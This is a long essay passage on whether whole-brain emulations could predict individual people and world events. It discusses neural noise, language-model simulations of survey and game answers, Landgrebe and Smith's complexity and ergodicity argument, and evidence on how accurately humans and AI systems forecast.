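In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) measured how far a tiny disturbance spreads in a living brain. They recorded from inside neurons in the barrel cortex of rats, which processes touch from the whiskers, and found that one extra spike in a neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to.

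If each of those 28 spikes had the same effect, the next step would add 784 and the one after that nearly 22,000. The total can't keep growing this way, because the whole cortex would soon fire at once. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* points out that neurons in barrel cortex fire irregularly but at low average rates, which implies that the network resists large swings in overall activity. So the extra spike probably changes which neurons fire, and when, much more than how many fire.

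London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, not on the exact timing of each spike. If so, emulation would be much easier, because a model could get the timing wrong and still behave correctly.

Some parts of the cortex are much less noisy than this suggests. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from one layer of the barrel cortex while mice felt for objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch, and the responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible. Part of what looks like noise in other experiments may therefore come from animals moving differently each time. Strong sensory input may also stop neurons' activity from diverging.

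Small disturbances can sometimes affect behaviour. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* describes experiments in which stimulating a single neuron in the motor cortex could make a whisker move. Stimulating one in the barrel cortex had a weak but statistically significant effect on the animal's behaviour. But the barrel cortex neuron fired a rapid train of spikes, so this result doesn't show that one stray spike could change a decision.

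### Climate and weather

In a talk on emulation, Sandberg compared an emulated brain to a simulated atmosphere and said roughly that he was interested in the climate, not the weather. AI Impacts puts the limit of weather forecasting at about ten days, but averages of past weather remain useful for much longer. An emulation could likewise have its original's temper, sense of humour and taste in food even if no week of its life matched the original's exactly.

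If a woman has been a committed vegetarian for thirty years, her character determines that she won't order the steak at dinner. But if she likes the mushroom risotto and the lentil curry almost equally, her choice between them is close to a coin toss.

A simple model of choice shows why an emulation would predict strong preferences more reliably than close choices. Suppose a person compares how much two dishes appeal to her, and noise in her brain shifts the comparison by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. If the risotto's appeal exceeds the steak's by three standard deviations of this noise, she picks the risotto 99.9% of the time. If it exceeds the curry's by only 0.1 standard deviations, she picks the risotto 54% of the time. Now suppose the emulation underestimates the risotto's appeal by 0.2 standard deviations. It still picks the risotto over the steak 99.7% of the time, but it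 now favours the curry over the risotto, picking the risotto only 46% of the time.

Suppose a woman chooses between risotto and curry nearly at random, so that even a perfect emulation of her would predict her order only 54% of the time. Any of her friends could predict that she won't order the steak, so an emulation isn't needed for that. Emulation would be most valuable for predicting choices she would make reliably, but for reasons nobody else knows. For example, she might turn down an excellent job because of something that happened to her as a child in the town where the job is.

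The comparison with climate has a weakness, because a single decision can change a person's long-term habits. Suppose she is torn between jobs in two cities, and the original takes one while the copy takes the other. Ten years later they may have different friends, habits and politics. Habits are therefore easy to predict only while the circumstances that support them last.

Predictions over years would also need good rules for how the emulation changes over time, because an emulation that never changed would keep habits the original person would have dropped. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could probably ignore the growth of new neurons, but only if it had to be faithful for no more than a few days.

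### When the copy and the original have different experiences

Even without noise or errors, a copy would diverge from its original, because the two would receive different inputs from the moment of scanning. If a future scan left the original alive, that person might walk home while the copy woke up in a simulated room and learned that it was a copy, news that would change how most people behave.

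Researchers would have to control the inputs to tell this apart from a faulty model. They could record everything a person saw and heard during a test, then play the recording to several runs of the emulation.

| Comparison | Possible causes of a difference |
|---|---|
| Two runs of the emulation with the same inputs | Noise |
| Two runs of the emulation with different inputs | Noise and different experiences |
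| The original and the emulation with the same inputs | Noise and faults in the model |

If an emulation differs from the person more than two of its own runs on the same inputs differ from each other, the emulation is probably faulty. A very noisy emulation could pass this test by accident, so researchers should also check that its answers to a repeated question vary about as much as the person's do.

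The recording would only work for short or passive tests. If the emulation turned its head at a different moment from the original, the recorded video would no longer show what it should be seeing.

If the scan kills the original, the emulation can be tested only against choices the person made earlier. It might remember making those choices, so a correct answer could show only that it has a good memory. One solution is to test the person shortly before the scan and rely on the amnesia that Sandberg and Bostrom expect. Another is to use hundreds of choices too trivial to remember.

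Sandberg and Bostrom also describe a looser test, a personalised version of the Turing test. The emulation passes if people who know the original can't tell which of the two is answering them. Its answers have to be typical of the person but don't have to match what the person actually said.

### Predicting people from interviews

A language model can predict what a person will do from what they have said about themselves, without any information about their brain. The most thorough attempt is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which the team has since revised using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

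An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and their views on current issues. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. In one game, a player decides how much money to share with somebody else. Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything except the interview, which showed how consistent they were.

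The team gave the language model each person's interview, survey answers or both, and told it to answer as that person would. They withheld the answers the model had to predict and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped too much with the interview.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in the games, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
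|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, or the average in the games | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| A different model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

If a person's own consistency is the upper limit on accuracy, the best survey result is only about four percentage points below that limit. An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was a percentage of participants' own consistency, not the percentage of answers predicted correctly. Figures calculated this way make weak methods look good. Giving everybody the most common answer would score 75%.

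*Identity from the Outside* also points out that the study compared recorded answers. The study did not test whether a model could convince people who know the person well, or stay accurate over years. Three of the study's authors later co-founded a company that sells simulations of people, but they had designed the study and collected the data before then.

The results for the games were much worse. Interviews and surveys did not make the predictions any more accurate, and the model did no better than guessing the average for everybody. People's own choices were consistent, with a correlation of 0.90 between choices made two weeks apart, but the correlation between their choices and the model's was about 0.5. Part of the trouble was that the model chose whatever would earn the most money more often than people did.

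### Centaur and experimental choices

Training a model on people's choices can improve its predictions of them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, further trained an existing language model on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They held back a tenth of the participants for testing. The model predicted each of these people's next choice from their earlier choices in the same experiment.

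Centaur's average score corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the choice the person made. The equivalent figures are about 57% for psychologists' specialised models and about 56% for the language model without the extra training. These figures aren't directly comparable with the survey percentages, because they measure how much probability the model assigned to the person's choice and the experiments offered different numbers of options.

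Centaur also worked in some situations that differed from its training. It was trained on one task told as a story about spaceships looking for treasure, and it still beat the specialised model when the story was about magic carpets. It also did better than the original language model on logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately left out of its training.

Binz and colleagues then had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices by itself. In one task, it produced a mix of strategies similar to the mix people use. This is evidence that it can imitate a population, but imitating a particular person is harder. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating Centaur's success as a sign that it works like a human mind. Those concerns don't matter to someone who only wants predictions in familiar situations.

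### Digital twins in new situations

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how well models of individuals handle unfamiliar questions. They built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, finances and other subjects. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would apply for a certain job or share a certain article.

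Each prediction's score depended on how close it came to the person's actual answer on the answer scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, predicting 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only the person's demographics scored 0.746, one given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Using more than 500 of the person's answers, rather than only demographics, therefore made almost no difference to accuracy.

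The twins were somewhat better at ranking people, for instance at identifying who was more likely to share an article. The average correlation between twins and people was still low, at 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Using Centaur as the underlying model made the results worse.

The twins also resembled one another too much. Their answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to copy. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem when models predicted people's personality scores from text they had written. A model can have a low average error by guessing close to the population average, but it then does badly on people with unusual personalities.

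Some of the twins' apparent successes may also come from memory. In a famous experiment on default options, the twins strongly preferred the default, in line with the published results. In a new experiment on the same effect, they showed no such preference.

Park and colleagues got better results with richer information and a newer model. Their simulations matched the actual person 73% of the time and a simulation with no personal information 64% of the time, so they had captured something specific to each person. But their survey questions covered politics, religion and family, which the interviews had also covered, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about many things that the twins' 500 questions had not covered. Simulations built from interviews or questionnaires seem to work well when the new questions resemble the old ones, and much less well otherwise.

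### What a brain scan would have to add

An emulation could predict a person's survey answers only a little better than an interview can. Even a perfect emulation would be as inconsistent as the person, so a single run would match their earlier answers only about 79.5% of the time.

Running an emulation many times could predict a person's answer more accurately than that person's own earlier answer does. Suppose somebody answers yes to a question 90% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time, but a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. Researchers could find such tendencies by running the emulation repeatedly and taking its most common answer. They could also find many of them with a good model built from interviews.

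Predictions for the economic games have much more room to improve. People's choices in the games were very consistent, yet neither a two-hour interview nor a survey revealed what they would do. More interviewing might not help much, since removing 80% of the interview lowered accuracy on the survey by only 2.3 points. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, such as how they use their computers. If that worked, it would be far cheaper than scanning a brain.

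Emulation should have its biggest advantage in new situations. Linssen and Koene compare a weather model based on the statistics of previous days with one that simulates currents of air. The two might make similar forecasts, but Linssen and Koene expect the simulation to work better in conditions it wasn't fitted to. An emulation of a person could have the same advantage, provided it has the right mechanism. They also warn that missing synapses during tracing could erase or distort memories. Those memories might be what made the person hard to predict from records.

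Emulation would have to be much more accurate to justify its cost. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of tests. An hour of emulated thought would cost about $40,000 in computing by the central estimate, and the scan required beforehand would kill the person. Researchers can simply ask people who are still alive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* similarly doubts that emulations would reveal much about human values that people and language models can't reveal more cheaply. The case for emulation is therefore strongest when someone has died, left a well-preserved brain and never recorded the answer to an important question.

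A fair test of an emulation would use questions that the person answers the same way twice but that models built from interviews and other records get wrong. If the emulation got many of these right, the scan would have captured information missing from the records. Researchers could try a version of this test on mice first, by checking whether emulations predict differences between individual animals that models built from records of their behaviour do not.

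## The argument that an emulation cannot predict events in an open world

An emulated economist would have only the contents of one brain to work with, but next year's inflation depends on millions of other people and on accidents that no brain scan recorded. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody will ever build such an emulation, because brains are too complex to model. They also argue that even a perfect copy would be no use as a model of an open environment, where new things keep happening and old patterns stop holding.

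### The argument in three premises

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, set out the argument about brains in 2022. In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith said more about the brain's surroundings. The combined argument has three premises:

1. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
2. The human brain is a complex system, and so are its surroundings.
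3. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.

If all three are true, nobody can emulate a brain, and no computer can reliably predict what happens around it. Landgrebe and Smith add the premise that emulation is the only way to general AI, and conclude that general AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the same core argument in the expanded second edition and added a chapter on the status of physics. Saba (2022), in a review that shares the book's title, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, thought the first edition might be the best case anyone had made against human-level AI.

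The argument depends on what "complex", "adequate" and "nobody can" mean. A complex system is more than a complicated one. In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) gives a rough description of the seven features that Landgrebe and Smith look for in a complex system.

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Parts come and go, and new kinds of part can appear |
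| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part affect one another in different ways, and a part's role can change |
| Force overlay | All four basic physical forces are at work |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the system's possible states don't predict its path |
| Drivenness | Energy from outside keeps the system from settling down |
| Context-dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting |
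| Chaos | Small differences at the start can become large ones later |

Simon calls a system with all seven features "fully complex" and gives the weather and the stock market as examples.

A model is adequate as long as its errors are too small to matter for its purpose, according to the book's definition, which *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) quotes. For example, a forecast that is good enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella may be useless for landing an aircraft.

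Landgrebe and Smith argued in 2022 that general AI is impossible because of limits in mathematics itself, not because of a shortage of data or computing power. They compared it to a perpetual motion machine.

### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

If you roll one die a thousand times, the average will be close to 3.5. If a thousand people each roll a die once, their average will be close to 3.5 too. A process like this is ergodic, which means that the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories:

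lim<sub>T→∞</sub> (1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> X(t) dt = E[X]

Here X(t) is the quantity of interest at time t. The left side is its average over a single history as the history's length, T, grows without limit. E[X] is its average over all possible histories.

Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a bottle of water in perfect equilibrium. Over time, each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so following one molecule for long enough would show where all of them tend to be. They say this stops being true if somebody heats or shakes the bottle.

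People's lives are often non-ergodic. If a woman is choosing between jobs in two cities, watching her for decades in the city she picks won't reveal the average outcome across both.

### Peters' gamble

Landgrebe and Smith show how far the two averages can diverge with a gamble borrowed from Ole Peters, who writes about ergodicity in economics. In each round, a player's wealth is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the mean wealth over all possible histories grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who wins half the time loses about 5% a round.

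After 100 rounds the difference is enormous:

| | Calculation | Multiple of starting wealth | Result of starting with $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all possible histories | 1.05<sup>100</sup> | About 131 | About $13,150 |
| Median player, with 50 wins | 0.9<sup>50</sup> | About 0.005 | About 52 cents |

A player needs at least 56 wins to finish with more than they started with, and about 14% of players will get them. Beating the mean takes at least 62 wins, which only about 1% of players will get. That 1% accounts for roughly 98% of the mean. Someone who looked only at the mean would think the gamble was very good, although it ruins almost everybody who keeps playing.

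However, a non-ergodic process can still have a good model. The rules of this gamble never change, so anyone who knows them can calculate the mean, the median and the chance of any particular result. They can't predict who will be lucky, but the same is true of ordinary coin tosses.

A non-ergodic process can even be easy to predict. Suppose a bag contains one coin with two heads and another with two tails. Somebody draws a coin at random and tosses it forever. Every sequence of tosses is all heads or all tails, while the average over both coins is half heads, so the process is non-ergodic. After seeing a single toss, anyone can predict all the others. A fair coin is ergodic, but nobody can predict its next toss better than chance.

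Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this objection, replying that Peters' gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems because they lack its recurring patterns. This is a fair reply, but it makes non-ergodicity much less important to the argument, because the obstacle to prediction would then be the lack of stable patterns, which is a separate property.

Real complex systems also have some stable patterns. Winters are colder than summers, and people mostly sleep at night. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems can work, and cite language models' mostly correct grammar as an example. They therefore need to show, for each kind of prediction they rule out, that the available patterns are too few or too weak. The result could easily differ between predictions of next week's electricity demand and predictions of next decade's wars.

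### When the past stops being a guide

Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity to the way AI systems learn. In the most common kind of machine learning, software adjusts a model until its average error on past examples is small. Developers then use that error to estimate the model's future error. The estimate is reliable only if future cases come from the same source as the past ones, with the same mix of easy, hard and strange cases. If the source changes, even a very small error on past examples doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

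Suppose a casino runs Peters' gamble for 100 rounds and then lowers the losing multiplier from 0.6 to 0.5. A model fitted to the first 100 rounds would predict that a typical player will keep losing about 5% a round, but the loss is now about 13%. The model could not have predicted the change, because the first 100 rounds contained no sign of it.

Landgrebe and Smith treat a non-ergodic process as one whose data keep changing in this way, but not every non-ergodic process is like that. The casino's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a learner can master it by recording the multipliers, as long as the casino keeps its rules fixed. Much of the skill in forecasting is finding something that stays the same while other things change. A learner who recorded only each player's wealth might do badly, because wealth soon reaches levels that weren't in the data.

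A model can still work without a guarantee that it will. The fish model by Lueckmann and colleagues and the mouse model by Wang and colleagues both worked on stimuli unlike those in their training, but in both cases the brain stayed much the same. Landgrebe and Smith also worry about a world where the causes change, as when a government rewrites a law or somebody invents a new weapon.

Conversation is a harder case for Landgrebe and Smith's argument. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review on Astral Codex Ten, quotes their book's claim that new behaviour can emerge at every stage of a complex process, so that the data come from "a constantly changing, evasive distribution". They concluded that nobody could collect enough examples to train a machine to converse properly. The reviewer replied that language models had already mastered syntax and were making progress on meaning. Language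 models have improved much since then, and can hold long conversations on subjects their developers never thought of. Either conversation has more stable patterns than Landgrebe and Smith believed, or a machine can learn to converse well without the kind of sample they thought it needed.

People have no guarantee about the future either. A gambler who had played the first 100 rounds would also expect the old rules to continue. But she would change her mind the first time she lost half her money. An emulation with good update rules could do the same, but a frozen one would soon forget the loss.

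### One brain and one history

Landgrebe and Smith's objection to an exact copy doesn't depend on the three premises. They argue that the copy would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system, so it would have the same forecasting problem as the original.

Suppose a gambler has played 100 rounds of Peters' gamble and won 62 of them. She started with $100 and now has about $30,700. If she judges the odds by her own experience, she will put the chance of winning at 62% and expect her wealth to grow by about 6% a round. The true chance is 50%, so she should expect to lose about 5% a round. An exact copy of her brain would contain the same memories and make the same mistake, and a copy that gave the correct odds would be a less accurate emulation.

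The objection is right that copying a brain does not add experience the original lacked. An emulation of an economist who has lived through only a few recessions remembers only those few, however detailed the scan.

But people also learn from other people's experience. The gambler could read the records of a thousand other players and discover that they won half their rounds. Economists study recessions that happened before they were born, or in countries they have never visited. A copy would keep that knowledge. The problem is worse for events that happen to the whole world at once, such as a nuclear war, because everybody shares the same history and an expert can't count how often one broke out on other Earths.

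Running an emulation many times would show different ways the brain's history could go. It would show how the world's history could go only if somebody supplied a good model of the world to generate the news the emulation received.

### Building something without being able to predict it

Several critics dispute the first premise, that engineers need a model that predicts the system's behaviour. Rapaport points out that people build steam engines without a complete mathematical analysis of them. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer similarly notes that people routinely build things they don't understand.

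Simon's example of the Game of Life helps explain how this is possible. The game is a grid of squares that turn on and off according to a few simple rules about their neighbours. Simon notes that you still have to run the program to see what it will do. A programmer can therefore produce the behaviour without having any shortcut for predicting it.

Whole-brain emulation relies on the same idea, so an emulator would not need an equation for a conversation or a decision. The first premise is therefore too strong if "predicts" means forecasting the whole brain's behaviour by a method quicker than running the model.

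A weaker version of the argument still holds, because an emulation needs the right local update rules and starting state. A programmer chooses both in the Game of Life, but researchers have to measure them in a brain, and they don't yet know the brain's update rules.

### Whether a brain is too complex

The second premise is harder to dispute. Brains consume energy, change with experience and respond to their surroundings, so they plainly have several of the seven features. Simon doubts that they have all seven, because researchers disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is. It may instead be in or near a "critical" state, on the border between order and chaos. In his 2024 paper, Simon accepts for the sake of argument that brains are fully complex, and mentions evidence that activity in the cortex is sometimes chaotic or weakly chaotic.

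Even if they are, chaos would only stop a copy from following its original for long, not from thinking just as well.

Rapaport raises a different worry about this premise. At one point Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable technological predictions. This makes the third premise true almost by definition, but it also means that nobody can call the brain a complex system without first showing that it can't be modelled that well. Defining complex systems by the list of seven features avoids this circularity, but Landgrebe and Smith then have to show that a system with those features can never be modelled adequately. Most of the disagreement is about whether they have shown this.

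### Impossible, or only unknown

Rapaport challenges the third premise by distinguishing two meanings of "cannot". It could mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, or that no method of modelling them could ever exist. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first.

Mathematicians sometimes prove that a method can't exist. The best-known case is the halting problem, which is to find a single procedure that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no such procedure exists. Landgrebe and Smith mention this result as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book.

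Landgrebe and Smith come closest to making this argument in a short passage that Simon examines. They call a computer a "logic system", meaning that it follows explicit rules, and argue that anything it runs can only model another logic system. Simon replies that this confuses what a model is made of with what it represents. A weather program runs on orderly hardware but still represents the weather.

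Simon is more impressed by the rest of their case, a long survey of existing mathematical methods and where each one fails, and grants the premise for the sake of argument because of it. Mathematicians have also shown that some questions about dynamical systems have no general method of solution, but it isn't clear that an emulation would ever need to answer them.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue against waiting for new mathematics. In 2022 they wrote that the discovery would have to be even more far-reaching than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had concluded that it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and points out that nobody in a hunter-gatherer society could have imagined calculus either. The opinions of two physicists who died decades ago are weak evidence about the future of mathematics, especially now that AI systems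 are solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

Landgrebe and Smith's more recent wording also weakens the claim. In 2022 they said that the obstacle was not a shortcoming in data or in human brains. In October 2026 they answered an argument from physics that a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system, including a brain. They called that principle an unproven conjecture, but said they were not claiming that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once they are known. They claimed that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions, a problem they called the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". They added that they don't think the human mind can create the necessary mathematics.

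A limit on what people can measure or invent may turn out to be permanent, but it is very different from a theorem. On this account, an emulation would work if somebody had the right information, so it is no longer comparable to a perpetual motion machine, which would break the laws of physics however much its inventor knew.

### Exact predictions and useful ones

The other way to attack the third premise is to ask how good a model has to be. Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith's statement that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine meant to replace people in complex tasks, and asks whether people's own predictions are exact. In an example he borrows from the physicist Frank Wilczek, someone flying a hot-air balloon doesn't need to know what every atom of the gas is doing, and would only be distracted by having to think about it. Every useful model leaves things out, and Rapaport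 argues that a mind that tried to track everything could not act.

Rapaport goes too far when he says that "adequate" means "perfect" to Landgrebe and Smith, because their definition allows errors that don't matter for the model's purpose. But the definition also creates a problem for them, because it means that whether a complex system has an adequate model depends on the purpose. For example, no weather model is adequate for planning a picnic two months ahead, but there are fairly good ones for tomorrow.

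Space missions show that prediction doesn't need an exact solution. The motion of three or more bodies under one another's gravity generally has no exact solution that anyone can write down, and it can be chaotic. Yet NASA landed the OSIRIS-REx probe on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought back samples, and crashed another probe, DART, into a different asteroid to change its path. Simon takes this to suggest that people often find a good enough approximation when they want one badly enough. But asteroids are easier to predict than people, who learn, trade and change their minds. Simon also points out that NASA can't predict the weather a month ahead.

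Landgrebe and Smith also distrust approximations because, they argue, the errors grow exponentially. Errors often do grow this way, which limits how far ahead a model can forecast, but its short-range forecasts may still be good. The obvious standard for an emulation asked about world events is whether it forecasts as well as the person it was copied from. To meet that standard, the emulation would need only a copy of that person's imperfect way of thinking about the world, rather than a model of the whole world.

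### A copy of somebody, or just a mind

Simon also argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Meteorologists can build a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do, even though nobody can predict exactly which houses a real hurricane will hit several days ahead. Similarly, Simon argues, it might be possible to build a system with human-level intelligence even if it is impossible to copy a particular brain well enough to predict that person's every choice.

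Simon compares this to drum machines in the 1980s. They couldn't reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing, but people still made music with them.

This is a good defence of general AI and of a "species generic" emulation, which has human abilities without being a copy of any particular person. It is a weaker defence of predicting individuals, because on this view some of a person's most evenly balanced decisions will stay unpredictable.

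Forecasting world events falls somewhere between the two. An emulation of a good forecaster doesn't have to choose the same lunch as the original, but it must preserve the knowledge and habits of judgement that made the original's forecasts good. Nobody knows how accurate a copy would have to be to preserve them.

### The parity reply

According to the parity reply, an exact copy of a person who copes well with new situations should cope equally well given the same inputs, because it has the same internal processes. Rapaport makes a similar argument about language, which is that people manage to converse despite its complexity, so a machine might too, unless people have some mysterious ability that no machine could have.

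Landgrebe and Smith accept nearly all of this reply's premises. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this ability is what they mean by intelligence. They are materialists, so they don't attribute the ability to anything outside physics. They also don't claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. Together, these statements imply that a computer running the right model of a brain would also respond adequately to new situations.

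This seriously weakens the part of Landgrebe and Smith's case that concerns the brain's surroundings. If a brain can cope with an open world without an adequate mathematical model of it, a faithful copy doesn't need one either. The open world therefore gives no extra reason to think emulation will fail, and the only dispute is whether anyone can make the copy. Landgrebe and Smith could avoid this result by insisting that a brain does something no computer could do even with a complete description of the brain, but they would then have to withdraw what they said about known dynamics.

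However, the reply doesn't show that an emulation could forecast events, because coping with a surprise is different from expecting it. A driver who comes round a bend and sees a fallen tree can brake in time without having predicted that the tree would fall.

As Simon reconstructs the argument, people cope with complex systems, a computer could do so only by modelling them adequately, and no adequate model exists, so the brain can't be a computer. Simon replies that "cope" could mean either doing as well as someone with an adequate model would, or muddling through with rules of thumb. People don't cope in the first sense. Nobody knows whether it will be raining on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so they pack both an umbrella and sun cream, and most investors fail to beat the market. People do cope in the second sense, but a computer can follow rules of thumb too.

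This reply is convincing, but it also lowers expectations for emulation. If people mostly get by without predicting complex systems, an emulation of a person won't be exceptionally good at predicting them. It would take precautions against uncertain events, as people do.

### What is left of the argument

After these replies, Landgrebe and Smith's case against emulation rests on the practical claim that nobody will ever measure and understand a brain well enough to copy it. The evidence so far is mixed. Landgrebe and Smith count every organism as a complex system, yet the fly model by Shiu and colleagues predicted some reflexes well, while models based on the worm's wiring have done badly. Better experiments could strengthen or weaken the claim, so it is empirical rather than a claim of mathematical impossibility.

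Their objection about a single history is narrower and holds up better. An emulation begins with what its original knew and can improve only through further learning, better data or more time to think. Running more copies helps only a little, because averaging their forecasts would remove much of the random variation between them but not the mistakes they all inherited. For example, copies of the gambler who won 62 rounds would all recommend the gamble.

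## What forecasting records show about predicting from past experience

No human emulation exists, so there is no record of how well one forecasts. But an accurate emulation of a good forecaster would at first forecast about as well as that person, and researchers have measured how well people forecast. Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that a brain contains only one history, these records show how well people can predict from it. Researchers have also measured how well AI systems forecast, and an emulation would have to add something to those systems' forecasts to be worth its cost.

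### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. An event that happens counts as 1 and an event that doesn't counts as 0. Suppose a forecaster answers three questions:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the government fall by June? | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Will the central bank cut rates in March? | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
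| Will the two countries sign a treaty this year? | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

Her score is 0.54/3 = 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. A bolder forecaster who answered 100%, 100% and 0% would be right about two of the three questions but score 0.33, which is worse than always saying 50%.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives reference points, though on a scale where every score is doubled. On the scale used here, a person who says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.16, about the same as a mid-ranked forecaster in one large tournament. A person who says 93% and is right 93% of the time scores about 0.065, close to the scores of the best superforecasters. Scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable, because anyone can score close to zero on easy questions, such as whether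 the sun will rise.

### How well superforecasters do

The Good Judgment Project, a research group that entered a series of forecasting competitions, put the top 2% of its forecasters in teams together after the first year. These teams did significantly better than all the other groups, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) explains that the questions covered several subjects and concerned events a few weeks to several months away.

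Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of how accuracy changes with how far ahead people forecast. Superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, a difference of about eight months.

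Specialist knowledge seems to matter less in forecasting than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that they answered in 2022 and that resolved by mid-2025. An emulation of a superforecaster might therefore forecast as well as an emulation of an expert.

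### Forecasts over years and decades

Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look, but how quickly depends on the subject. In earlier research on forecasts one to five years ahead, Philip Tetlock found that experts struggled to be more accurate than people from other fields. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. An emulated economist would probably have the same trouble forecasting inflation.

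Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about two things that change slowly, national borders and the list of countries with nuclear weapons. The forecasts covered the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster on subjects where expertise had given no advantage in the shorter forecasts. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that the nuclear experts could still distinguish, up to 25 years ahead, countries that would acquire the weapons from those that wouldn't.

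This is encouraging for an emulation of the right expert, but the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. The subjects also changed slowly, which made them easier to forecast than most. Better evidence is scarce because a proper experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out.

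Long-range forecasters also tend to underestimate how fast risks add up. If a war has a 1% chance of starting each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. An accurate copy of a forecaster who badly underestimates this chance, giving 1% for the whole century, would make the same error.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main benchmark comparing AI systems with superforecasters, and sets 500 yes-or-no questions for it every two weeks. Half are "market questions" from websites where people bet on or forecast events, and half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as stock prices and Wikipedia. The two halves count equally towards the score. As Epoch AI notes, the models can't have memorised the answers, because the events haven't happened yet.

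In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the best AI systems had an adjusted Brier score of 0.102, and that superforecasters scored 0.017 better. The leading AI score had improved by 0.015 in a year. At that rate, AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

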